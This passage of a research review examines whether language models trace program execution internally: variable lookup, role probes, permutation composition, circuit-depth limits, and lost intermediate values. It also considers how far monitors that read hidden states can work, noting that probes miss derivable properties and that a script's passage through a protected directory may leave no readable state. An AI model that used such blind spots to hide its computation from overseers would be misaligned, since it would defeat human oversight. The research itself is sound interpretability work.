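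*Assign and Add* (2026) describes how such labels arise in another small transformer, which learned to add two variables. In one layer, each number attends to the variable it belongs to and picks up that variable's name. In a later layer, the `=` sign of the sum attends to the numbers labelled with the names of the variables being added.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model gathers the whole program state in one place. They trained linear probes to read the values of all variables from the hidden state at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes got 31% of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete state only 9% of the time. Even the 9% may overstate how well the probes do, because one position in 16 comes after the first line, when only one variable has been assigned.

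Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the information it needs for the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the question being on the last line, which can't affect the hidden states of the lines above it. While processing the assignments, the model can't yet distinguish `z`, which will matter, from `m`, which won't, so it should carry values along the distracting chains too. It seems more likely that most of the state is present but spread out, with each line holding the value of its own variable. A probe for program state would then have to read several tokens.

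### The shortcut that stayed

The fully trained model still uses the rule of favouring line 1. When the answer is on line 1 and at least two hops from the question, the model mostly moves the number straight to the final colon in its first layers, without passing it along the chain. Throughout later training, patching this direct route changed the answer in over 80% of such programs. When the answer is on another line, the chain-following mechanism overrides the line 1 rule's result. The rule for line 2 faded as the model learned to follow chains.

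Because the model keeps the shortcut, it makes errors on some unfamiliar programs. When the researchers varied program length from 2 to 25 lines, the model stayed accurate if the answer was on line 2 or later. If the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The model can follow references, but the older shortcut interferes. Its failures on short programs with the answer on line 1, which should be among the easiest, therefore don't show that it lacks this ability.

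No training program had more than four hops, but accuracy also stayed high on chains of up to 13, as long as the answer was not on line 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of a systematic method. I'm less sure what it means. If each hop takes about one layer, starting at layer 6, the model has too few layers for 13 hops, so it would have to combine hops in a way that the patching experiments did not examine. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because a 13-hop chain takes up 13 of the 16 assignments in a program of the usual length, which leaves very few wrong numbers to choose from.

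### Lookup in pretrained models

It's not obvious that a large pretrained model would develop the same mechanism, because it has to handle many kinds of text, while the small model only had to learn this task.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) found that a small number of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B do most of the linking between a variable's use and its definition in real Python and JavaScript code. Zhao and Du then hid one use of a variable, as in `return a + ?`, and asked for the missing name. The Qwen model was right 89.0% of the time in Python. Its accuracy fell to 85.3% with the eight strongest linking heads switched off, and to 88.2% with eight random heads switched off. The linking heads therefore contribute, but the model gets most cases right without these eight. The task also requires only the variable's name, which a model could often supply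 without knowing any variable's value.

Other models may rely on other heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters or fewer, using text that assigns cities to names. A filter that helped isolate the relevant heads in Pythia would have excluded the relevant ones in OLMo.

 

Position also matters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", with questions about who loves what. The models combine three methods: using the position of the right pair in the list, searching for the word in the question, and following a direct pointer to the answer. In one model with a list of 20 groups, position alone decided the answer near the beginning and the end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in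 the middle, where it tended to point to neighbouring groups. These lists are not code, but if the same holds for a long block of assignments, a model that makes a mistake should tend to return the value from a nearby line.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) is the closest test of whole chains, and it reports a different route from the small model's. In Qwen3-8B, the value stays where it was assigned until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain has one line or four. Before that, the query token collects the references, starting with the nearest. For `c = b`, `b = a`, `a = 3` (in any order), this amounts to working back from `c` towards `a` and fetching the 3 only at the end. Programmers would call this lazy evaluation, whereas the small model evaluates eagerly, passing values forward before the query.

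The difference matters when reading values from hidden states. If a model evaluates lazily, a probe on the line `c = b` might not find a 3, even though the model would answer 3 when asked. A linear probe can still identify which starting point a line leads back to, as far as the fourth line in Qwen3-8B. Pretrained models do sometimes move values, however. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in logic puzzles, truth values move from a variable's definition to the place where it is used in the middle layers. The effect is clearest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama-3.1 and negligible in Mistral.

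Whichever route they take, pretrained models are much less reliable at this than the small specialized model. Thirteen pretrained models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models tend to guess among the candidates when a two-step argument includes distracting premises. A three-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task also began by guessing, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. Transformers can evidently learn the lookup, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it.

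### Knowing what a variable is for

A model can know something about a variable without knowing its value. Consider this loop:

```python
total, best = 0, 0
for i in range(3):
    x = prices[i]
    total = total + x
    if x > best:
        best = x
```

Here `i` is a counter, `total` adds up the prices, and `best` keeps the largest price so far. These roles are the same for every list of prices, but the variables' values depend on the input. For the prices 4, 9 and 2, `total` ends at 15 and `best` at 9. A model that identifies the role of `best` can find its final value by looking for the largest price, without following the loop.

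Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested whether hidden states contain such roles. They took eleven roles from research on how people understand programs and wrote rules that assign them by analysing the code without running it. The rules gave a role to about 1.7 million variables in 126,926 files. A human annotator checked 660 variables and agreed with 86% of the roles the rules had assigned, but the rules had missed about a third of the roles the annotator found.

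The researchers then trained linear probes on five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each test pair consisted of a variable with a given role and a similar variable without it, both from the same programming language. The probes read the hidden state at an extra mention of the variable, such as `print(total)`, inserted after the relevant line, and reached an average AUC of about 0.91 in every model. At the variable's original mention, they did little better than chance at detecting edits that changed its role, because the expression that determines the role often comes later. The small model stores values to the right of the equals sign for the same reason.

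Names and familiar phrases could reveal many roles, so the study includes several controls. When the researchers replaced the variable's name with a neutral one, the probes' AUC fell by less than two points, to about 0.88. A classifier given only the code's text scored 0.72 on the same examples. A harder test changes the variable's role, for instance by turning `total = total + x` into `total = x`. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of 1,698 pairs, compared with 75% for the text classifier. This advantage is real but modest, and language models rather than people checked the pairs.

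The probes did much worse when they had to give a yes-or-no answer. At thresholds chosen beforehand, they still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables, because the edit lowered the score but usually not below the threshold. A monitor would face this harder task, since it would have only one program and no original to compare it with.

Vasson and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information when they write code. While three Gemma models solved short programming problems, the researchers added or removed directions associated with a role in the models' hidden states. Removing a direction eliminated the role from the resulting program in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. When the researchers counted only passing programs, neither adding nor removing these directions was clearly more effective than doing the same with random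 directions. In most cases, the intervention seems to have damaged the program rather than changed how it used a variable.

These experiments don't rule out that models use roles, because changing a direction throughout generation is a much cruder intervention than swapping one value at one token. So far, though, the evidence shows only that probes can recover roles, not that models use them. Even with a perfect role probe, we wouldn't know whether `total` is 15. The role labels come from rules that never run the code, so a model could assign them all without simulating any execution.

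## How many program steps fit in one forward pass

Looking up a variable is only half of what a simulation needs. Programs also change their variables, and each change can depend on the one before it. The following program does nothing but move three values around. The comments number the lines and give the values of `x`, `y` and `z` after each one:

```python
x, y, z = "A", "B", "C"
x, y, z = y, x, z    # 1: B A C
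x, y, z = x, z, y    # 2: B C A
x, y, z = y, z, x    # 3: C A B
x, y, z = z, y, x    # 4: B A C
x, y, z = z, x, y    # 5: C B A
x, y, z = y, x, z    # 6: B C A
x, y, z = y, z, x    # 7: C A B
x, y, z = x, z, y    # 8: C B A
```

A model that works through this program in order needs a new layer for each update, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the model can read the first state directly from line 1, the eight lines take seven layers. A hundred such lines would take 99 layers, more than most language models have.

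### Four ways to compose permutations

Each numbered line above is a permutation, which is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, in this case three values. Li and colleagues studied this task without the code. Their models read a sequence of permutations of three or five objects and predicted the order of the objects after each one. The study compares four methods a model could use.

The sequential method is the one in the comments, where the model computes each order from the previous one.

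The associative method combines the lines with each other before it applies them to the values. The lines have to stay in order, but the model can group them as it likes. Write line 1 as `yxz`, meaning that `x`, `y` and `z` receive the old values of `y`, `x` and `z`. Line 2, `xzy`, keeps the first of these and exchanges the other two. Together they amount to the single instruction `yzx`, which the model can work out without knowing that the values are A, B and C. In the same layer it can combine lines 3 and 4, lines 5 and 6, and lines 7 and 8. It then combines the results:

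| Round | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Start | `yxz`, `xzy`, `yzx`, `zyx`, `zxy`, `yxz`, `yzx`, `xzy` |
| 1 | `yzx` (lines 1–2), `xzy` (3–4), `xzy` (5–6), `yxz` (7–8) |
| 2 | `yxz` (lines 1–4), `zxy` (5–8) |
| 3 | `zyx` (lines 1–8) |

Applied to A, B and C, the last instruction gives C, B and A, as before.

The parallel method needs no extra layers for longer sequences. It works for three objects because their permutations behave like the turns and flips of a triangular tile. Each line of the program is equivalent to some number of turns (`zxy`, which moves the last value to the front), sometimes after one fixed flip (`yxz`). Lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 include the flip. Turning a flipped tile has the opposite effect, so a line's turns count as negative if the number of flips up to and including that line is odd. The eight lines contribute 0, +2, +2, −1, −1, 0, +2 and −2 turns, which add up to 2.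 Two turns change A B C to B C A. Because the total number of flips is odd, one flip remains, which changes B C A to C B A. The method only requires counting, which a transformer can do over many tokens at once.

The parity-associative method uses half of this shortcut. It counts the flips to find whether an odd or even number of two-object swaps produces the final order, which is called the order's parity. In the example the parity is odd, which leaves three of the six possible orders: A C B, B A C and C B A. The model then finds the right one by combining permutations in pairs.

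| Method | Layers for *T* permutations | *T* = 8 | *T* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | *T* − 1 | 7 | 99 |
| Associative | log₂ *T*, rounded up | 3 | 7 |
| Parallel (three objects) | a fixed number | same | same |
| Parity-associative | a fixed number for parity, log₂ *T* for the rest | 3, plus parity | 7, plus parity |

These counts assume that a model can combine two permutations in one layer, and a real model may need more.

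### What the trained models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each version of the task. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with 12 layers. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and several GPT-2 models, starting some from pretrained weights and others from scratch.

To tell the methods apart, they changed the first permutation in a sequence and used activation patching at one layer to restore the original hidden states from the first token up to some later token. If the model steps through the sequence, the restored states have to extend one token further at each layer. If the model combines pairs, the distance doubles at each layer. In the example, the effect of line 1 has reached line 2 after the first round, line 4 after the second and line 8 after the third. With the parallel method, once the first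 few layers have done the counting, only restoring the whole sequence helps.

In a parity-associative model, the pattern depends on whether the changed permutation alters the parity of the final order. If it doesn't, the pattern looks like pairwise combination. If it does, a partial restoration recovers everything except the parity, and the model gives an order with the wrong parity.

Every trained model's patching patterns matched either the associative or the parity-associative method. Each model's linear probe results matched the same method as its patching results, and the probes' accuracy at reading the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from pairwise combination. Li and colleagues note that a model using a given method must show that method's patterns, but the patterns don't prove that the model uses exactly that method.

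A separate probe for parity succeeded from the early or middle layers on in parity-associative models, but in associative models it failed at every layer or worked only at the last one. It failed even though the associative models got the order of the objects right, and that order determines the parity. A linear probe can evidently miss a property that follows directly from something the model has computed. In such a case, a monitor would do better to read the whole state and derive the property from it.

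Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they were pretrained and the parity-associative method if they were not, and size made little difference. Training on another task first could also steer a model towards one method. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use the parity-associative method. Models without pretraining that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative method.

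No model stepped through the sequence, but none could have made 99 updates in order, because no GPT-2 or Pythia model has more than 48 layers. The study therefore can't show what a model would do with a sequence short enough to step through. More surprisingly, no model learned the parallel method for three objects, which needs few layers and works at any length. Many models learned half of it, the parity count, and did the rest in pairs.

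Both types of model stayed accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, then dropped sharply in accuracy. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative models, the parity remained correct at lengths where the order was already wrong, so the model still ruled out half of the orders but chose badly among the rest. Li and colleagues found that these models combine the remaining information in a brittle way that may rely partly on memorization. At one round per layer, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 permutations, so the drop need not come from a lack of layers. The models were never trained past position 100.

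### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists describe the limits of depth using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. In NC1, depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate can take only a small number of inputs. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

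According to the blog Computational Complexity (2025), theorists typically use TC0 as a rough model of neural networks. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this more exact for transformers by proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

Composing permutations of three objects is in TC0, because a circuit can count the flips and turns. With five objects, counting gives only the parity of the result, because the 60 even permutations don't break down into parts that a circuit can count separately. As Li and colleagues explain, David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A method for doing it can also be used to evaluate any Boolean expression (a formula built from "and", "or"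 and "not") or simulate any finite-state automaton.

The proof expresses "and" as a rearrangement of objects. It uses two permutations, *p* and *q*, and two conditions. It applies *p* if the first condition holds, applies *q* if the second holds, then undoes *p* if the first holds and undoes *q* if the second holds. These steps cancel if either condition is false, but if both are true they leave the objects rearranged, as long as applying *p* before *q* differs from applying *q* before *p*. With five objects, *p* and *q* can be chosen so that the resulting rearrangement can itself serve as *p* or *q* in a larger expression, to any level of nesting. With three or four objects, the resulting rearrangements get simpler at each level until they no longer move any objects.

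Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose arbitrarily long sequences of five-object permutations in one forward pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this difference as widely believed but unproven, and its own hardness result for transformers depends on it.

In November 2026, *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) still listed the separation of TC0 from NC1 as an open question. The year's AI-generated results in complexity theory don't appear to have changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) names 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates the two classes. Later in November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and Computational Complexity's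 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it doesn't imply the matching separation for circuits of logic gates. The limit on transformers therefore still depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Even if the condition holds, the theorem is about sequences of unlimited length and doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. The models in the permutation study handled sequences of 100 permutations of five objects. A 40-layer model that combined permutations in pairs, one round per layer, could in principle handle about a trillion of them, far more than any prompt contains.

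Ordinary code is harder to combine in this way. To merge two stretches of a program, a model has to represent what each stretch would do from any starting state. For five objects there are only 120 possibilities. Three variables with 256 possible values each have 16.8 million joint values, and a stretch of code could send each of these somewhere different. Many loops do have a compact summary. In the 1,002-iteration loop from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, for example, each pass only copies and adds, so a small matrix describes any number of passes over known input. But consider a loop that repeats this line:

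```python
b = b // 2 if b % 2 == 0 else 3 * b + 1
```

The line halves even numbers and turns an odd `b` into 3`b` + 1. The branch depends on the current value, so running the line twice has four cases and running it ten times has 1,024. Combining the runs in advance helps the model little unless it finds a shorter description. For code like this, the model may have to compute the states one at a time, in which case the number of layers limits how many steps it can simulate.

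### How written-out steps lift the limit

A model allowed to write before answering can record the current order after each permutation. The next forward pass then only has to combine that order with the next permutation. For five objects, this means looking up one entry in a 120-by-120 table, which takes the same number of layers however long the sequence is. A model of fixed depth can therefore process a sequence of any length, provided it can find its place in the sequence and the text fits in its context window. This argument holds whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ.

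A very short text doesn't help in the same way. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) relies on a lemma that a model in TC0 can still solve only problems in TC0 if it writes just a logarithmic number of tokens before answering. This is because so short a text has few possible versions. For a sequence of length 1,000, the logarithm is about 10, and ten yes-or-no notes have 1,024 possible contents. A constant-depth circuit could check all of them at once and keep the one the model would actually have written. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the number of written steps for five-object permutations must therefore grow faster than the logarithm of the sequence length.

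A model that can combine eight permutations in three rounds could write down the order after every eighth permutation rather than after each one, so it would need only 13 written states for a sequence of 100. Those states would be correct, but the text would omit the orders in between, such as the one after the fifth permutation.

### A correct answer without a trace

Pairwise combination leaves out even more inside the model. In the worked example, calculating the final order produces the orders after lines 2 and 4, which are the combined effects of lines 1–2 and 1–4, but never the orders after lines 3, 5, 6 and 7. Half of the work goes into the instruction for lines 5–8, `zxy`. This is a rule that turns the state after line 4 into the state after line 8, not a state itself, so a probe trained to find the values of `x`, `y` and `z` would have no values to read there.

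The models in the permutation study eventually computed every order, because the researchers trained them to output the order after each permutation. But the orders did not appear one by one. If each layer performs one round, the orders after the fifth, sixth, seventh and eighth permutations would all become available in the third layer, each at its own token. A monitor could recover a complete trace from such a model by reading across the tokens in a late layer, but not by following a single token through the layers.

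Ordinary training on code doesn't require a model to predict the state after every line, so the model may compute only what it needs for the next token. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use these methods outside the permutation task. If they do, a model could correctly predict a script's final working directory without representing the directories the script passes through. A monitor checking whether the script enters a protected directory halfway through might then find no hidden state that contains the answer.

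## When a computed value reaches the answer and when it is lost

A model can also compute the right value partway through a forward pass and still give the wrong answer. The answer alone doesn't show whether this happened, because a model that never computed the value can make the same mistake. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen and colleagues looked for lost values by tracking answers through the layers of 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer coding model that is small and old by current standards. When it answered directly, it got 50.5% of a sample of CRUXEval output questions right.

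The 24,300 test programs fall into six equal groups: passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, choosing a branch, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Each is a short Python program whose result is a single digit. Here is one of them, slightly rewritten:

```python
def shift(rounds, a, b):
    for _ in range(rounds):
        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a

final = shift(4, 3, 4)
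```

The pair (`a`, `b`) starts at (3, 4) and becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the result is 5. A comment after the code begins "The value of final is" and stops just before the digit. The digit is one token, so the model has to produce it without writing any intermediate steps.

### Two readings of one hidden state

Both of the study's measurements use the hidden state $h^\ell$ at the last token of the prompt, after layer $\ell$. One is a linear probe, which the researchers trained separately for each model, group and layer. It chooses among eleven classes: the ten digits and "none of these". The examples for "none of these" come from similar programs with longer results, and this class lets the probe avoid naming a digit when the hidden state doesn't indicate one. The answer counts as recoverable at a layer if the probe's top choice is right.

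The other measurement tests whether the answer is decodable. The researchers copy $h^\ell$ into a second prompt that contains only the comment, placing it at the same layer and the last token. The remaining layers then produce scores, called logits, for the possible next tokens.

One complication is that the model strongly favours the digit 1 after this comment even when nothing has been copied in. The most likely digit is typically about 15 times as likely as the least likely one. The researchers therefore subtract the logits of the unaltered second prompt:

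$$C^\ell(h^\ell) = \text{softmax}(z^\ell_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose the digits 1 and 5 score 4.0 and 1.3 when nothing is copied in, and 4.5 and 3.5 when the hidden state is copied in. The model would still answer 1, but this method decodes 5, because the score of 5 rose by 2.2 and that of 1 by only 0.5. A value is therefore "decodable" if copying in the hidden state raises the score of the correct digit the most, even if the model would answer with a different digit.

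A hidden state might behave oddly in a prompt it didn't come from, so Chen and colleagues also ran a test that kept the original prompt. After a given layer, they stopped the comment's tokens from attending to the code. Accuracy changed with depth in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98).

### A gap of about ten layers

For each program, the researchers noted the first layer at which the probe was right and the first layer at which both readings were right. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average gap between the two was 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. These averages leave out programs for which both readings were never right at the same layer, about a third of the total in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

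The next table gives averages over all 16 models, as percentages of depth. The last column isn't exactly the difference between the other two, because it covers only programs that reached both points.

| Program group | First recoverable | First decodable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value passed along | 10.0 | 52.2 | 43.0 |
| Arithmetic | 19.0 | 45.0 | 30.1 |
| Branches | 17.2 | 49.6 | 34.1 |
| Nested calls | 18.5 | 48.4 | 33.3 |
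| Loops | 11.8 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| Unrolled loops | 15.8 | 43.4 | 31.2 |

If the example program matched the averages for loops in a 28-layer model, the 5 would be recoverable from about layer 3 and decodable from about layer 12. It would then have to persist through another 16 layers to reach the output.

Layer 3 is surprisingly early for a probe to read the result of four updates. Luck could explain some of this, since the study records the *first* correct reading. A probe that was right a fifth of the time, independently at each layer, would on average first be right at the fifth layer. However, real layers are far from independent, and the average gap stayed at around ten layers when Chen and colleagues required correct readings at three layers in a row.

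A more serious possibility is that the probe itself does the last step of the calculation. In the example, each pair of updates adds 1 to `a`, so for an even number of rounds the result *s* is the starting value of `a` plus half the number of rounds. If the hidden state encodes the starting value and the number of rounds as magnitudes, a linear probe can give each digit *k* the score 2*ks* − *k*², which is highest when *k* equals *s*. The probe would then find the answer even if the hidden state contained only those two inputs. Chen and colleagues checked that their probes had converged and that accuracy on unseen programs rose with depth, but neither check rules this out. The lookup experiments with Qwen3-8B are another reason for caution, because a value in those experiments stayed at the line that assigned it until the last few layers.

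The gap is longest for programs that pass a value along unchanged, which require no calculation, so calculation time alone can't explain it either. More likely, the middle layers convert digits, whether calculated or not, into a form that the later layers can turn into output.

When the researchers dropped the subtraction and let the model choose any token, hidden states from the first decodable layer produced the right answer in only 20% to 44% of runs, depending on the group. That was still clearly higher than the 3% to 18% they measured at earlier layers.

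### How runs end

Chen and colleagues sort the runs into four outcomes. A run is *resolved* if the answer becomes decodable and the model gives it, and *overprocessed* if the answer becomes decodable but the model gives a different one. If the answer is recoverable but never becomes decodable, the run is *misresolved* when the second reading settles on a wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers (an average probability of at least 0.5), and *unresolved* when it settles on none. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent, leave out the few runs in which the probe never found the answer:

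| Program group | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value passed along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Branches | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Nested calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

The last two outcomes don't always mean a wrong answer. When the model passed a value along, it answered correctly in 41% of the runs in which the answer was recoverable but never decodable. In an ordinary run the model can use the code up to the last layer, and the second reading misses any answer that depends on that access.

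On arithmetic programs, the model usually fails because later layers overwrite a correct value that has already formed. As the number of steps rises from two to four, the share of resolved runs falls from 42.6% to 12.6%, while the share of overprocessed runs rises from 25.4% to 47.5%. The layer at which the answer becomes recoverable hardly changes.

Nested calls show a different pattern. The following program, condensed from one of the study's examples, has three of them, and the value 2 becomes 1, then 2, then 3:

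```python
def inner(n):
    return n + 2 if n > 3 else n - 1

def middle(n):
    return inner(n) + 1

def outer(n):
    return middle(n) + 1

final = outer(2)
```

As the depth of nested calls rises from one to three, resolved runs fall from 61.1% to 2.5%, and unresolved runs rise from 19.1% to 57.4%. The answer becomes decodable in about 79% of runs at depth one but in 40% at depth three. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for nested calls comes before the answer is decodable, whereas for arithmetic it comes afterwards.

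The same figures suggest that nested calls have both problems. Overwriting gets worse with depth even faster in nested calls than in arithmetic. Of the runs in which the answer becomes decodable, the share that keep it falls from about 77% at depth one to 6% at depth three in nested calls, compared with a fall from 63% to 21% in arithmetic.

A survival rate of 6% is lower than the 10% a model would get by guessing digits, so it is unclear whether those runs ever had the right value. Over 28 layers, a reading that drifts from digit to digit will sometimes land on the correct one by chance. When the researchers required three correct layers in a row, about a quarter of the runs that had reached a decodable answer no longer counted as reaching one. Overprocessed runs were still common, so coincidence explains only part of the effect.

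### Putting the value back

If later layers overwrite a correct value, restoring it should repair the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on samples of up to 50 overprocessed runs per group. They took the hidden state from the first layer at which both readings were right and mixed it into the same run two layers later:

$$\tilde{h}^{\ell+2} = 0.7\,h^{\ell+2} + 0.3\,h^{\ell}$$

This corrected 47.8% of the answers on average, ranging from 36.7% for nested calls to 67.3% for values passed along. Mixing the state in six layers later corrected only about 26%. Replacing the later state entirely was also much less effective, probably because it discards everything the model has added since.

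The same mixing also made some correct answers wrong. When the model only had to pass a value along, this happened to 4% of correct answers, which makes the repairs convincing. In arithmetic, the mixing repaired 40% of wrong answers but also broke 40% of correct ones, so it may simply have flipped answers the model was nearly undecided about. Mixing in a hidden state from an unrelated program would help to distinguish real repairs from such flips.

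For unresolved runs, the researchers took the hidden state from the first layer at which the probe was right and mixed it into the hidden state four layers before the end. This corrected 22% to 38% of the answers, while 84% to 100% of the runs that were already right stayed right. Some early hidden states therefore contain something the last few layers can use to produce the correct answer, even though the model doesn't normally produce it without this intervention.

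The overwriting usually happens late. In 65 of 82 overprocessed runs where it could be located, the wrong digit permanently overtook the right one in layers 22 to 27. Attention accounts for most cases in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, while the MLPs account for most in the Llama and DeepSeek models, so a fix designed for one family might fail in another.

A monitor couldn't use these repairs directly, because choosing the layer to copy from requires knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues also built a score that doesn't require the answer. The score is high when, over the last quarter of the layers, the second reading concentrates on a few candidates and agrees with the probe. It separates resolved runs from the rest with an AUC of 0.85. This figure pools all models and program groups, so some of the separation may come from differences in difficulty between them.

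### Why a loop can be easier than its steps

The unrolled version of the first program sets `a = 3` and `b = 4` and then repeats the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 28.0% of the unrolled programs, compared with 35.5% of the loops, even though giving each update its own line might seem to make the task easier. The answer became recoverable at a similar depth in both forms, but it became decodable less often in the unrolled form.

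The researchers examined 107 matched pairs of programs that, like the example, update two variables. The right digit scored about the same in both forms until layer 21. By layer 26, its logit was 2.76 higher in the loop version, and the MLPs had contributed to this lead while attention had reduced it. To test whether the late MLPs caused the difference, the researchers copied their outputs from the loop run into the matching unrolled run, for about 70 pairs in which the unrolled answer was wrong:

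| What they copied | Logit gap closed (%) | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6 | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output, layer 26 | 59.8 | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26 | 10.9 | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output, layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5 | 0 of 70 |

Closing the gap brings the right digit's score closer to its score in the loop run, but the answer changes only if that digit ends up with the highest score. This is why 82.6% of the gap can close while only 13 answers change. The control, which copies from an unrelated program, covers only layer 26. At that layer, copying from the matching program closes 59.8% of the gap and copying from the unrelated one closes 29.5%, so about half of the single-layer effect doesn't depend on the matching program. The 13 corrections have no direct control. The experiment shows that late MLPs write much of the loop version's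 advantage into the hidden state, but it doesn't show why they do so.

The loop version may be easier partly because `shift(4, 3, 4)` includes the number of rounds. A model that has learned to add half of that number to the starting value of `a` can do so directly, whereas in the unrolled version it first has to count identical lines. A model that simulated each update should benefit from having a separate line for each one, so the loop version's advantage fits a shortcut better than simulation. But the loop version also puts the starting values right before the question, which might help with any method, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

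### The limits of one-digit answers

Restricting results to one digit lets the researchers compare the same eleven classes at every layer, but it also makes some answers easy to guess. In one branch program, a function returns 7 if its input is at least 42 and 3 otherwise. Both digits appear in the code, so a probe that detected only them could be right half the time without detecting which branch runs.

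These tests avoid longer answers, which the model may work out part by part as it writes. Chen and colleagues tried 200 programs with two-digit results and found the same kind of gap for the first digit. The second digit depended on what the model had already written, since a wrong first digit disturbed the reading of the second and substituting the correct one improved it. A monitor may need a file path or a list of deleted files, which takes many tokens. If the model works out the later parts only after writing the earlier ones, no hidden state at the start would contain the whole answer.

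### Steering what a model expects code to do

Two years earlier, researchers at Anthropic had changed the output that a much larger model predicted for a piece of code. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

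$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. The autoencoder that produced the code examples had about a million features for the model's middle layer, and fewer than 300 were active at a typical token.

One feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a variable misspelled as `rihgt` in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. The researchers then held this feature's activity at a chosen value during the forward pass. The model predicted an error message for correct code when the value was large and positive, and predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug when the value was large and negative. The model rewrote the code without the bug when the value was large and negative and the prompt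 ended with the symbol for a new line of input.

Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function called `bar` if `bar` added numbers or called another function that did, but not if `bar` led to multiplication. Forcing this feature to be active on other code made the model respond as if it had to add numbers.

These features carry information about what code does, and changing them changes the predicted result. But they are closer to a summary, such as "this will fail" or "this adds", and neither holds the value of a variable. A model can form such a summary without tracing the program's execution. The evidence also consists of selected examples rather than success rates, and Templeton and colleagues note that the rewriting was sensitive to details of the prompt.

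Later work gives more reason for caution about steering. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the approach on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders. They could extract features and steer with them in basic cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes. Results from a smaller model with different autoencoders can't refute the Claude 3 Sonnet examples, but they suggest that a few successful demonstrations are weak evidence that steering works reliably.

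Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found intermediate values in Claude Opus 4.5's hidden states as it completed `( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =`. They read each state by estimating which words it makes the model more likely to produce, averaged over many contexts. The value 21 became the top reading about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the values in this order, as expected if it calculates step by step. This is one arithmetic expression rather than a program, but it shows that a large model can calculate successive values within a forward pass.

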